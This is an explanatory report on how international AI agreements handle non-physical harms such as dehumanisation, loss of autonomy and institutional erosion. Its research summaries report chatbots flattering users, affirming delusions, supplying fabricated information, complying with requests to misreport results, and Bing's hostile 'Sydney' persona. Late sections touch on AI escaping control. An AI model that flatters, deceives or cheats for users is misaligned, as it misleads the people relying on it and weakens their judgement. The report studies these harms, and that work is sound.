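# How International AI Safety Agreements Treat Non-Physical Harms to Society

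## Which harms and which agreements are in question

In May 2023, an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*). There was no explosion and nobody was hurt, but many people believed there had been one, some of them because a news outlet had reported it.

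Since that year, governments, companies and scientists have written a series of international texts meant to keep AI from doing damage. Some are summit declarations or company promises, and a few are law. Physical dangers, such as an AI system that helps someone build a weapon, are the easiest to write into them. Non-physical harm, meaning damage to people or societies that is not bodily injury, property loss or environmental damage, is harder to define, and drafters can easily mention it in a preamble without asking anyone to act on it. In the Pentagon case, traders who sold during the dip suffered a property loss, while the false belief and any effect it had on trust in the news were non-physical.

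Physical harm is injury to people and damage to property or the environment. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have used roughly that definition for decades. According to *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), it lasted because people can see and count physical harm and hardly anyone disputes that it is bad. Older machines were also unlikely to cause other kinds of harm, since they ran on fixed rules inside a single industry.

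Psychological harm is emotional or mental suffering in individuals, including dependence and distress. Fearnley and colleagues would include it in safety assessments but exclude systemic harm. They deliberately set a low threshold, so passing frustration counts as well as the onset of a mental illness. How much psychological harm is acceptable is then decided in the risk assessment, as with physical harm.

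Systemic harm is damage to groups, institutions or social structures that builds up from many acts and that nobody can trace to one event. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" as a legal category for something different, large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The phrase is labelled "EU sense" below.) Weidinger and colleagues explain why systemic harm is so hard to observe by separating three layers of testing. Tests of a model's output can show how often it gets facts wrong, and studies of its users can show whether they believe the errors. The third layer covers effects on society, such as whether a country's readers still trust their newspapers. The first two layers can't show this because it depends on things outside the model, such as fact-checkers and the habits of the press.

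These kinds of harm overlap. Britain's National Health Service has used a voice assistant called Dora to hold routine consultations with patients by telephone. According to a study that Fearnley and colleagues cite, clinicians may burn out faster if Dora takes all the easy cases and leaves them only the difficult ones. Burnt-out clinicians make more mistakes, so a psychological harm to staff can lead to physical harm to a patient. Weidinger and colleagues point to the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, where psychological and systemic harm overlap. Each case is one teenager's illness, but the effect on any single user may be too small to detect, and the pattern appears only across a population. Physical and systemic harm overlap in public health. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation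 Harms*, classify one person's declining health as physical harm and damage to public health as societal harm, but acknowledge that enough sick individuals are likely to add up to a public health problem.

### Eight harms to follow

Eight non-physical harms recur in the literature often enough to be worth tracking from one agreement to the next.

1. Dehumanising treatment: treating or perceiving people as less than full persons, for example as data points or interchangeable cases. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, mention image-tagging software that confuses people with animals.
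2. Loss of autonomy. Human autonomy is a person's ability to form beliefs and make decisions that are their own, and to act on them competently. A system can take decisions away from people, and people can also hand them over until they are no longer good at making them.
3. Manipulation and degraded public information: covertly steering what people believe or do, and filling the common stock of information with false or poor material.
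4. Institutional erosion: the gradual loss of an institution's ability to do its work, be held to account or keep public trust, while its outward form remains. A court whose judges signed machine-written rulings unread would still look like a court.
5. Concentration of power: the owners of the most capable systems gain a hold over the economy or the state that nobody else can check.
6. Discrimination: worse decisions, worse service or a worse public image for some groups. Research that Shelby and colleagues cite found that speech-recognition systems had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.
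7. Loss of work and its social role: lost wages, and with them the skill, standing and daily company that a job provides.
8. Cultural homogenisation: a narrowing of languages, styles and ideas when very many people draw on the same few systems.

The list of harms is a choice, and the items overlap. A welfare office that replaced its caseworkers with a scoring program could dehumanise claimants, discriminate against some of them, put people out of work and weaken its own capacity as an institution. Discrimination and job loss also cost people money, but they are on the list because they damage people's standing and social cohesion, which compensation may not repair.

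### How published taxonomies sort them

Researchers have proposed many schemes for classifying AI harms. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects them in a database whose 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Three schemes matter most here: Shelby and colleagues' scheme, Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 scheme, revised in 2023, and Abercrombie and colleagues' human-centred taxonomy of 2024. None uses exactly the eight headings above, so the matches in the table are approximate.

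| Harm | Shelby and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 version | Abercrombie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising treatment | Representational (demeaning social groups) | Representation and toxicity | Psychological (dehumanisation) |
| Loss of autonomy | Interpersonal (loss of agency or control) | Human autonomy and integrity | Autonomy (agency loss) |
| Manipulation and degraded public information | Societal (information harms) | Misinformation; malicious use | Psychological (manipulation); societal and cultural (information degradation) |
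| Institutional erosion | Societal (political and civic harms) | No area of its own | Political and economic (institutional trust loss) |
| Concentration of power | Societal (macro socio-economic harms) | Socioeconomic and environmental | Political and economic (power concentration) |
| Discrimination | Representational; allocative; quality-of-service | Representation and toxicity | Human rights and civil liberties (discrimination) |
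| Loss of work and its social role | Societal (macro socio-economic harms) | Socioeconomic and environmental | Societal and cultural (job losses) |
| Cultural homogenisation | Societal (cultural harms) | Representation and toxicity | Societal and cultural (cultural dispossession) |

The differences come largely from how each group worked. Shelby and colleagues read 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, noted every harm described in them and clustered the results into five themes. Three of the themes concern discrimination in how systems portray groups, how they share out resources and how well they work for different people. Those three themes grew out of 35 raw codes, while the single theme of societal harm combines 68, covering information, culture, politics, the economy and the environment. The themes are uneven because the researchers kept terms the machine-learning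 literature already agreed on and wanted few enough headings for a practitioner new to the subject. As a result, anyone who uses only the top-level headings has three categories for discrimination but only one for harms to society as a whole.

A harm can also become more prominent when a taxonomy is revised. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas, none of which was autonomy. The closest entries, on over-reliance and on exploiting users' trust, were listed under human-computer interaction. The 2023 version, which covers systems that produce images, audio and video as well as text, makes human autonomy and integrity a separate area. Institutional erosion still has no area of its own, although the 2023 paper names political polarisation and trust in public media among the things that testers could study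 across a whole society.

Abercrombie and colleagues, working as a group of more than 25 volunteers, based their taxonomy on a public repository of over 1,500 incidents and issues. They tested drafts by repeatedly labelling 39 of the incidents, making more than 1,000 annotations in total. The taxonomy has nine types of harm and 69 specific harms, and it comes closest to naming all eight. Its weakness for this report is that it relies on recorded incidents, and a slow decline in the quality of a civil service rarely produces one. Annotators may mark a harm as "actual" only if published accounts of the incident explicitly state that it happened.

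Slattery and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they coded each risk by who or what causes it, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it arises before or after the AI is released. Some entries, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", were too broad to code. When a decline has thousands of small contributors, there is no good way to say who caused it.

The category a harm is placed in also affects how it is understood. If dehumanisation is classed as a representational harm, it seems to concern how a system depicts groups, which a developer might address with better training data. Abercrombie and colleagues define it more broadly, to include how systems treat people, but class it as a psychological harm. Neither scheme easily fits a claimant whom a program treats as a case number but who feels no distress.

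Researchers still use these classifications. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms, uses Shelby and colleagues' categories, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of real incidents, builds on the other two groups' work.

### What kinds of agreement there are

A summit declaration is a text that states and bodies such as the European Union endorse at an international meeting. It is not legally binding. A government that ignores one risks little beyond embarrassment, which is partly why governments with very different views on AI can sign the same declaration.

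A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or a state. No court or regulator can enforce it, and whoever made it can usually rewrite it. The best-known example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made at the time of the Seoul summit. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Scientific assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, have no signatories and oblige no one to act, although governments may commission them and nominate experts to advise on them. They influence agreements indirectly, because people who draft the other kinds of text can borrow their lists of risks. If the scientists leave out a harm, it has one fewer route into an agreement.

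Treaties are open to states, and to international organisations where the treaty admits them. A state that signs a treaty normally takes on its duties only once it has ratified the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, and enough others have ratified it for it to enter into force. The treaty generally affects companies only through the laws that the state passes to comply. The main AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024.

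The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, meaning a law that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt and that applies directly in all 27 member states. Companies do not sign it and cannot opt out of it. Strictly speaking, it is not an international agreement, but this report includes it in the comparison because it applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems into the EU, and because authorities can fine companies that break it.

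The declarations come from four summits:

- Bletchley Park, United Kingdom, 1–2 November 2023 (AI Safety Summit)
- Seoul, South Korea, 21–22 May 2024 (AI Seoul Summit)
- Paris, France, 10–11 February 2025 (AI Action Summit)
- New Delhi, India, February 2026 (India AI Impact Summit)

### Six levels of coverage

Saying that a declaration "covers" autonomy could mean many things, so the scale below separates the possible meanings into levels. The scale is original to this report, and no government, court or standards body uses it. The right-hand column shows one invented sentence about loss of autonomy, reworded for each level.

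| Level | What the text contains | The invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing on the harm | Developers will build AI systems that do not endanger life. |
| Invoked as a value | The good that the harm would damage | Respecting human autonomy, developers will build AI systems that do not endanger life. |
| Named as a risk | The harm itself, as something AI can cause | AI systems can endanger life and can weaken people's ability to decide for themselves. |
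| Tied to a duty | An actor who must do something about the harm | Before release, developers shall check whether a system weakens people's ability to decide for themselves, and shall correct it if it does. |
| Measured | A method for finding out how much harm there is | Before release and every year afterwards, developers shall compare how well people decide with and without the system, and shall publish the result. |
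| Enforced | A body that can penalise a breach | The regulator shall fine a developer that does not publish the result, and shall suspend a system that fails the agreed standard. |

The fifth level is harder to meet than it seems. According to Weidinger and colleagues, a directed test requires someone to choose the harm, turn it into something observable, measure that, and judge the result against a standard, and this process involves value judgements. Their survey of tests that existed up to October 2023 found 83 for representation harms, many of them narrow, but very few for human autonomy or socioeconomic harm. A drafter who wanted to write a sentence at the fifth level that autumn would have had very little testing to draw on.

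Each harm gets its own level, so one text can contain an enforceable rule on discrimination and omit cultural homogenisation. A mention in a preamble counts as a value or a named risk at most, whatever its wording. Declarations and voluntary commitments can rank no higher than "measured", because by definition nobody can enforce them. Scientific assessments don't fit this order, because they can measure a harm without placing a duty on anyone. Their entry reads "measured, without a duty". The level describes only the text, not how it is applied. States may be slow to ratify a treaty full of duties, and a regulator may never use its power to fine.

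## How AI can dehumanise people and weaken their autonomy

People use "dehumanisation" to mean three things. An office can process someone as a case without hearing what they have to say. Other people can see someone as less than fully human. And people can begin to see humans in general as somewhat machine-like because the machines around them have come to seem human. A system's design leads to each harm in a different way, and the evidence for each also differs.

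### Cases without a hearing

An office that processes people as cases first decides which facts about them to record. A program turns those facts into a score, which determines whom the office investigates. If staff see only the score, they cannot explain it to the person it concerns, who then cannot respond to the reasons behind it. The harm is that this person is denied a hearing, so it occurs even when the score is right and nobody involved thinks badly of them.

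The Dutch childcare benefits scandal affected tens of thousands of families. Parents receive a contribution to their childcare costs in advance, and the tax authority checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the authority used a risk-classification model to score applications and choose which ones its staff would examine by hand. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official who received a high-scoring file got no explanation of what had raised the score.

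Law and policy caused the rest of the harm. The authority could stop payments while it investigated. It read the benefits law as requiring parents to repay the full amount for small faults, such as a missing signature, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials refused payment plans to parents they had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Early official estimates were that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the compensation scheme later recognised more than 30,000.

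In December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the following month. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing applicants' nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

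It is hard to say how much of this the model caused. Many families came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency, and the repayment rule applied to everyone the authority caught, regardless of how it had found them. Officials with only paper files could have ruined the same people. But the model led officials to suspect people without being able to explain why, and they could still act on those suspicions.

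### Letting a machine do the cheating

A manager who tells a program to recover as much money as possible never has to decide to wrong a particular family. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that kind of distance changes how people behave. In a standard task from behavioural research, participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one US cent for each point reported, so anyone could cheat without risk. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a program report them, using one of three ways of instructing it.

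Of the people who reported die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among those who had to write an explicit rule for each possible roll, about 50% among those who chose a set of examples to train the program on, and about 15% among those who set a dial somewhere between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit". In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate the reporting. About half did, and their results were almost the same as in the first experiment.

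Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's dislike of seeing themselves as cheats. A vague instruction lets people profit from a lie they never had to spell out. This explanation fits the results for the dial, but it fits those for the explicit rules less well, because those participants did have to spell out the lie. Their honesty still fell by about 20 percentage points, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps delegating an act is enough to make it feel less like one's own.

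The results were more reassuring when people delegated in ordinary language. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine, roughly a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. Many of the 975 people who carried out the instructions refused to cheat fully when asked, although they were paid to comply, whereas GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most, while vaguer reminders about fairness had less effect.

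Those models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were a few cents, and the die-roll task has no victim whom a participant could picture, though Köbis and colleagues added a tax-evasion task, in which cheating harms others, to get closer to real life. Applying the percentages to a benefits office is therefore guesswork. The finding about refusal matters more there, because a clerk who balks at an order gives the claimant some protection, which disappears if the office replaces the clerk with a compliant program.

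### When machines seem human

Dehumanisation, or seeing someone as less than human, is usually a matter of degree. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) defines it as failing to credit others with a full capacity for rational intention or emotional experience. Psychologists distinguish a mechanistic form, in which a person seems cold and shallow like a robot, from an animalistic form, in which they seem to lack self-control and refinement.

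Software can encourage users to see a particular group as less human. The image-tagging program in Shelby and colleagues' review, which confused people with animals, showed its users a demeaning portrayal of a group. Some users may then assume that members of that group feel less, and treat them worse. Kim and McGill cite older research linking such perceptions to worse treatment. People were less willing to help hurricane victims from another group when they overlooked the victims' capacity for emotions such as anguish, and customers fixated on price punished service staff more harshly after bad service. These findings concern how people act once they already see others as less human, so they don't show how often a program's output changes anyone's view.

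Kim and McGill's experiments concern people's view of humans in general. They theorise that when a designer gives a machine social and emotional skills, users attribute a mind to it and begin to group it with people. They argue that because users still see this mind as a lesser one, their idea of what people are like shifts down towards the machine. Similarly, people who think about one politician caught in a scandal then trust politicians in general less.

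The table lists the five main experiments. Kim and McGill preregistered all of them (recorded their plans in advance) and recruited participants online. The effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Participants | What they saw | Outcome | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh treatment of workers (1–7): 3.04 after dancing, 2.64 after parkour | *d* = 0.38 |
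| 451 | The same videos, with the robot described as having either ordinary or superhuman senses | Dehumanisation of people (1–7). Ordinary: 3.32 after dancing, 2.99 after parkour. Superhuman: 2.83 after dancing, 3.16 after parkour | *d* = 0.32 for ordinary senses, −0.37 for superhuman |
| 651 | A description of an AI therapist, an AI for medical diagnosis, or a program that summarises surveys | Dehumanisation of people (1–7): therapist 3.12, diagnosis 2.92, survey program 2.86 | *d* = 0.21, therapist against survey program |
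| 280 | An article about AI that understands emotions, or about AI that does not | Chose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one after reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses: 65% against 52% | 13 percentage points |
| 331 | A customer-service assistant that adapts to the caller's emotions, or one that summarises the caller's details | Gave a $0.25 bonus to a mental health fund for service staff: 37% against 50% | 13 percentage points |

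The harsh treatment in the first experiment consisted of replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking their every movement with a wristband. The difference was statistically significant for the shakes and the rooms but not for the wristband.

The second experiment is the most informative because its result reversed. Participants who watched a robot with X-ray vision dance dehumanised people *less* than those who watched it do parkour. If people thought less of humans simply because an impressive machine made humans look inferior, X-ray vision should have made matters worse. Kim and McGill attribute the reversal to superhuman senses reminding viewers that the robot belongs to a different category. This also suggests an inexpensive remedy. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025), a summary of the research, advises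 companies to stress what is non-human about their AI and to tell customers clearly when they are dealing with a real person.

The size of the effect is uncertain, and so is its direction in some of the experiments. In the gift card experiment, participants in the comparison group read that AI lacks human empathy and cannot feel as people do. This may have raised their opinion of humans, and the other article may not have lowered anyone's. The third experiment avoids this problem because its survey program was fairly neutral, but the effect there was small. Participants also gave their answers within minutes of a video or a short text, and Kim and McGill claim only a change that is "at least transiently" present. Somebody who talks to an emotionally skilled chatbot every day for a year might change further in the same direction, or might get used to it and distinguish people from machines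 more sharply than before.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also affect how its user sees a person they are complaining about. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with their users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. One set of requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had voted against the person asking, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. The human advice used for comparison came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, so it mostly reflects American social norms.

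Cheng and colleagues then tested how such advice affects people. In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined themselves in it, and saw either a flattering or a critical AI response. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Participants gave all their ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

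Participants flattered by the AI felt more in the right, by about two points in imagined quarrels and one point in real ones. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 1.45 points lower for imagined quarrels and 0.49 points, or about 10%, lower for real ones. The smaller effects come from live chats, which are the better guide to ordinary use. Personality, attitudes to AI and demographics made little difference, which counts against the idea that only vulnerable users are affected.

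The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider their point of view. This may explain how the advice influences people, though Cheng and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory. Sycophancy comes closest to dehumanisation here, because the absent friend or partner appears only as the user describes them. None of these experiments measured whether participants thought of that person as less human.

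Both experiments compared flattering advice with critical advice, and neither had a group that received no advice. Part of the gap could therefore be a benefit of the critical chatbot, which may have made people readier to apologise than they would have been on their own. This hardly matters to a designer, since the less sycophantic model is better either way, but it weakens the case that chatbots are making people worse. The experiments also measured intentions rather than actual apologies, and the "dependence" in the title refers to greater trust and a stated willingness to use the model again.

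In the version that *Science* published in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants and put the extra endorsement at 49%. The main result held, and a single conversation was enough to reduce people's willingness to take responsibility and make amends.

### Signs of lost autonomy in real conversations

Experiments can isolate a cause, but they can't show how often a problem arises in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

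Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

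Sharma and colleagues' definition overlaps with human autonomy as defined earlier but leaves out most of competence. They count a lost skill only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values, so a driver who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars would not count. Someone who can no longer write a difficult letter, but is happy with the letters Claude writes, would probably not count either. The study cannot settle whether that person has lost autonomy.

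Transcripts rarely show what a user really values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured a conversation's potential to weaken the user's autonomy, rather than whether it did. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded this potential in the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied fabricated information, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. At the same rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would produce 76,000 such cases. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. They made up less than 1% of conversations on software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use.

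In some of these conversations, users asked Claude to write every line of their romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. In others, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side of the story. Claude agreed with what users already believed, including elaborate stories about surveillance and persecution, more often than it invented falsehoods.

Evidence of actual harm was even rarer. Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some regretted messages that Claude had drafted for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, since users who regret something may never return to mention it. They found no sign of actual harm to value judgements, but users would also be least likely to notice this kind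 of harm.

The model's grades may not be accurate enough to support the percentages by topic. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the grades fell within one step of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale. A one-step error can turn a mild case into a moderate one, and the percentages depend on that distinction. The data come from single conversations with one company's product, so they cannot show whether anyone's judgement weakened over months. The researchers published their grading instructions, so other companies could run the same count. Weidinger and colleagues found very few tests of autonomy in 2023, and this method adds one based on real use, although only a company that holds the conversations can apply it.

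Sharma and colleagues also graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers do not claim to know the cause. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed, and users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

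Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowering potential more often than to conversations in general. Approval was well below average where users had come to regret an action, but above average where they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments likewise rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. Much of this harm will therefore not show up in user complaints.

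Cheng and colleagues worry that training models on such ratings will make sycophancy worse. A test by Sharma and colleagues gives this only partial support. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, which scores possible answers by how much people would like them. On 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, selecting the answers that one preference model scored highest made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common, so that model did not protect users from them.

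### A month of daily chatbot use

Trials that last for weeks can reveal more about dependence than shorter ones. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Four of the eleven authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

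Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole group. Every participant used a chatbot, so neither change is strong evidence of chatbots' effects. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

Random assignment allows a comparison between designs. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. One might expect a more humanlike machine to have the opposite effect, though the advantage shrank or disappeared among people who used it for longer each day. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who could choose any topic, but also less dependent. All these effects were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the coefficients for voice and topic were 0.04 or less.

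Heavy users were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people, and were more dependent on the chatbot. Heavy use may not have caused these differences, because Fang and colleagues assigned people to voices and topics but not to heavy or light use. Although they adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, someone whose month was going badly may simply have talked to ChatGPT more. Few people used it very heavily, since the average was just over five minutes a day and the maximum under half an hour. Earlier studies that Fang and colleagues cite found that chatbots reduced loneliness, at least in the short term, and this trial does not contradict them.

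Chatbot users can be compared with people who use no chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to do a control activity without AI, and checked daily that they did so. The study was also designed to test whether lonelier people come to see the chatbot as more human, and whether this changes how they deal with other people. Such a link would connect dependence to the effects Kim and McGill studied.

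Even a control group of that kind would miss some effects on society. If half the pupils in a class spend their evenings with a companion chatbot, the other half have fewer classmates to talk to. A trial that assigned chatbots to individual pupils would treat the other half as an unaffected comparison group, even though they had lost company too.

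## How AI can gradually weaken social institutions

Many separate choices can together weaken institutions. A benefits office saves money when it replaces caseworkers with software, and so does a newspaper that automates its court reports. Both decisions may be sensible, and neither is intended to reduce the public's influence over benefits or the news. Several researchers fear that enough decisions like these could reduce it anyway.

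### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. If AI takes over the work, that reason weakens. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation. This could happen without AI rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

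People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because institutions need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to build schools even if nobody can vote it out. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unplanned influence matters more than the deliberate kind. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

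In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives businesses a reason to produce those things. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach households through wages. Companies whose managers reviewed every decision would fall behind faster competitors. Employers and students would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would make people easier to replace. People might still grow richer through shares or state benefits, while less of the economy responded to what they wanted.

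Culture has depended on people too, because only people could spread ideas. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could flourish because machines reproduce it easily. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly through training data, which did not require anyone to find it useful.

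A state needs people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and apply the law, and these people can refuse. An official can interpret a harsh rule mildly, and a soldier can decline to fire on a crowd. Köbis and colleagues observed such refusal on a small scale when many of their human participants rejected instructions to cheat, while most of the AI models complied. If software replaced the officials and soldiers, a government would meet less resistance. Elections could continue even as ministers relied on AI to recommend and draft laws and interpret existing ones.

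Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state and the economy can harm each other as well as correct each other's problems. Tobacco companies spent decades using their economic power to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking, and AI companies have similar reasons to resist regulation. Attempts at correction can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, nobody would go hungry, but citizens would come to rely on the state for money just when it no longer needed their taxes.

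Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with people unable to afford land, energy or food, and possibly with human extinction. Institutions could erode long before that happens, or without it ever happening. So far their argument rests on reasoning about incentives, but they suggest ways to check whether the process is under way, such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much widely read material people still write.

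### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state is a country whose government relies largely on outside income, such as oil revenue, and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use such states to show what happens when a government needs its people less. Citizens who pay little tax participate less in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and social elites loyal. Government income from AI profits could have the same effects.

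Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, draw the same comparison. They borrow a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5, a value picked only for illustration, a rise in capital's share from 40% to 80% cuts the maximum from about 46% of GDP to about 18%. The government could make up the difference by taxing AI companies, but it would then have more reason to please them.

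Norway is an obvious challenge to the comparison. It already had a parliament and an established civil service when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained a democracy. Most rich countries now adopting AI also have working institutions. But Norway has kept taxing its citizens heavily and saves much of its oil income in a national fund. It may have avoided the problem partly because it chose to keep depending on its people.

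Political scientists also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined the data and found that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments had taken control of their oil industries. This timing fits the rentier argument, which depends on governments receiving the oil revenue themselves.

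Even where the comparison works, it supports only part of the hypothesis. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free healthcare and many public jobs, although those citizens have little power to remove their rulers. This suggests that people could lose political influence and still live well. The Gulf economies also depend on migrant workers, who have almost no political voice, just as plantation owners once depended on slaves. Being needed protects people mainly when they can withhold their labour, so Kulveit and colleagues' starting point requires a right to refuse work as well as demand for it.

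In another respect, AI poses a greater danger than oil wealth does. Rulers of oil states still need human soldiers, police officers and officials, so they have to keep at least those people on their side. AI could remove this need as well.

### Weakened institutions and sudden shocks

An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Researchers usually picture a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system escaping control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses build up and interact, weakening institutions until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. For example, a country can usually survive a disputed election if voters trust its courts and newspapers, but the same dispute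 might bring down the government if few voters believed either.

If gradual disempowerment is under way, public services might still become faster and the economy might boom, so the usual statistics would not show it. If accumulative risk is building, institutions should become worse at absorbing shocks, which researchers could in principle observe after a bank failure or a cyberattack. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to determine how much damage would bring a society to the critical threshold. Until that is known, almost any period of calm is compatible with the accumulative risk hypothesis.

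### What institutions lose from within

Kulveit and colleagues focus mostly on what happens once AI can replace people on a large scale. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that today's AI systems already do serious damage inside institutions, even when staff use them as intended. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine, which organisations such as hospitals put into practice.

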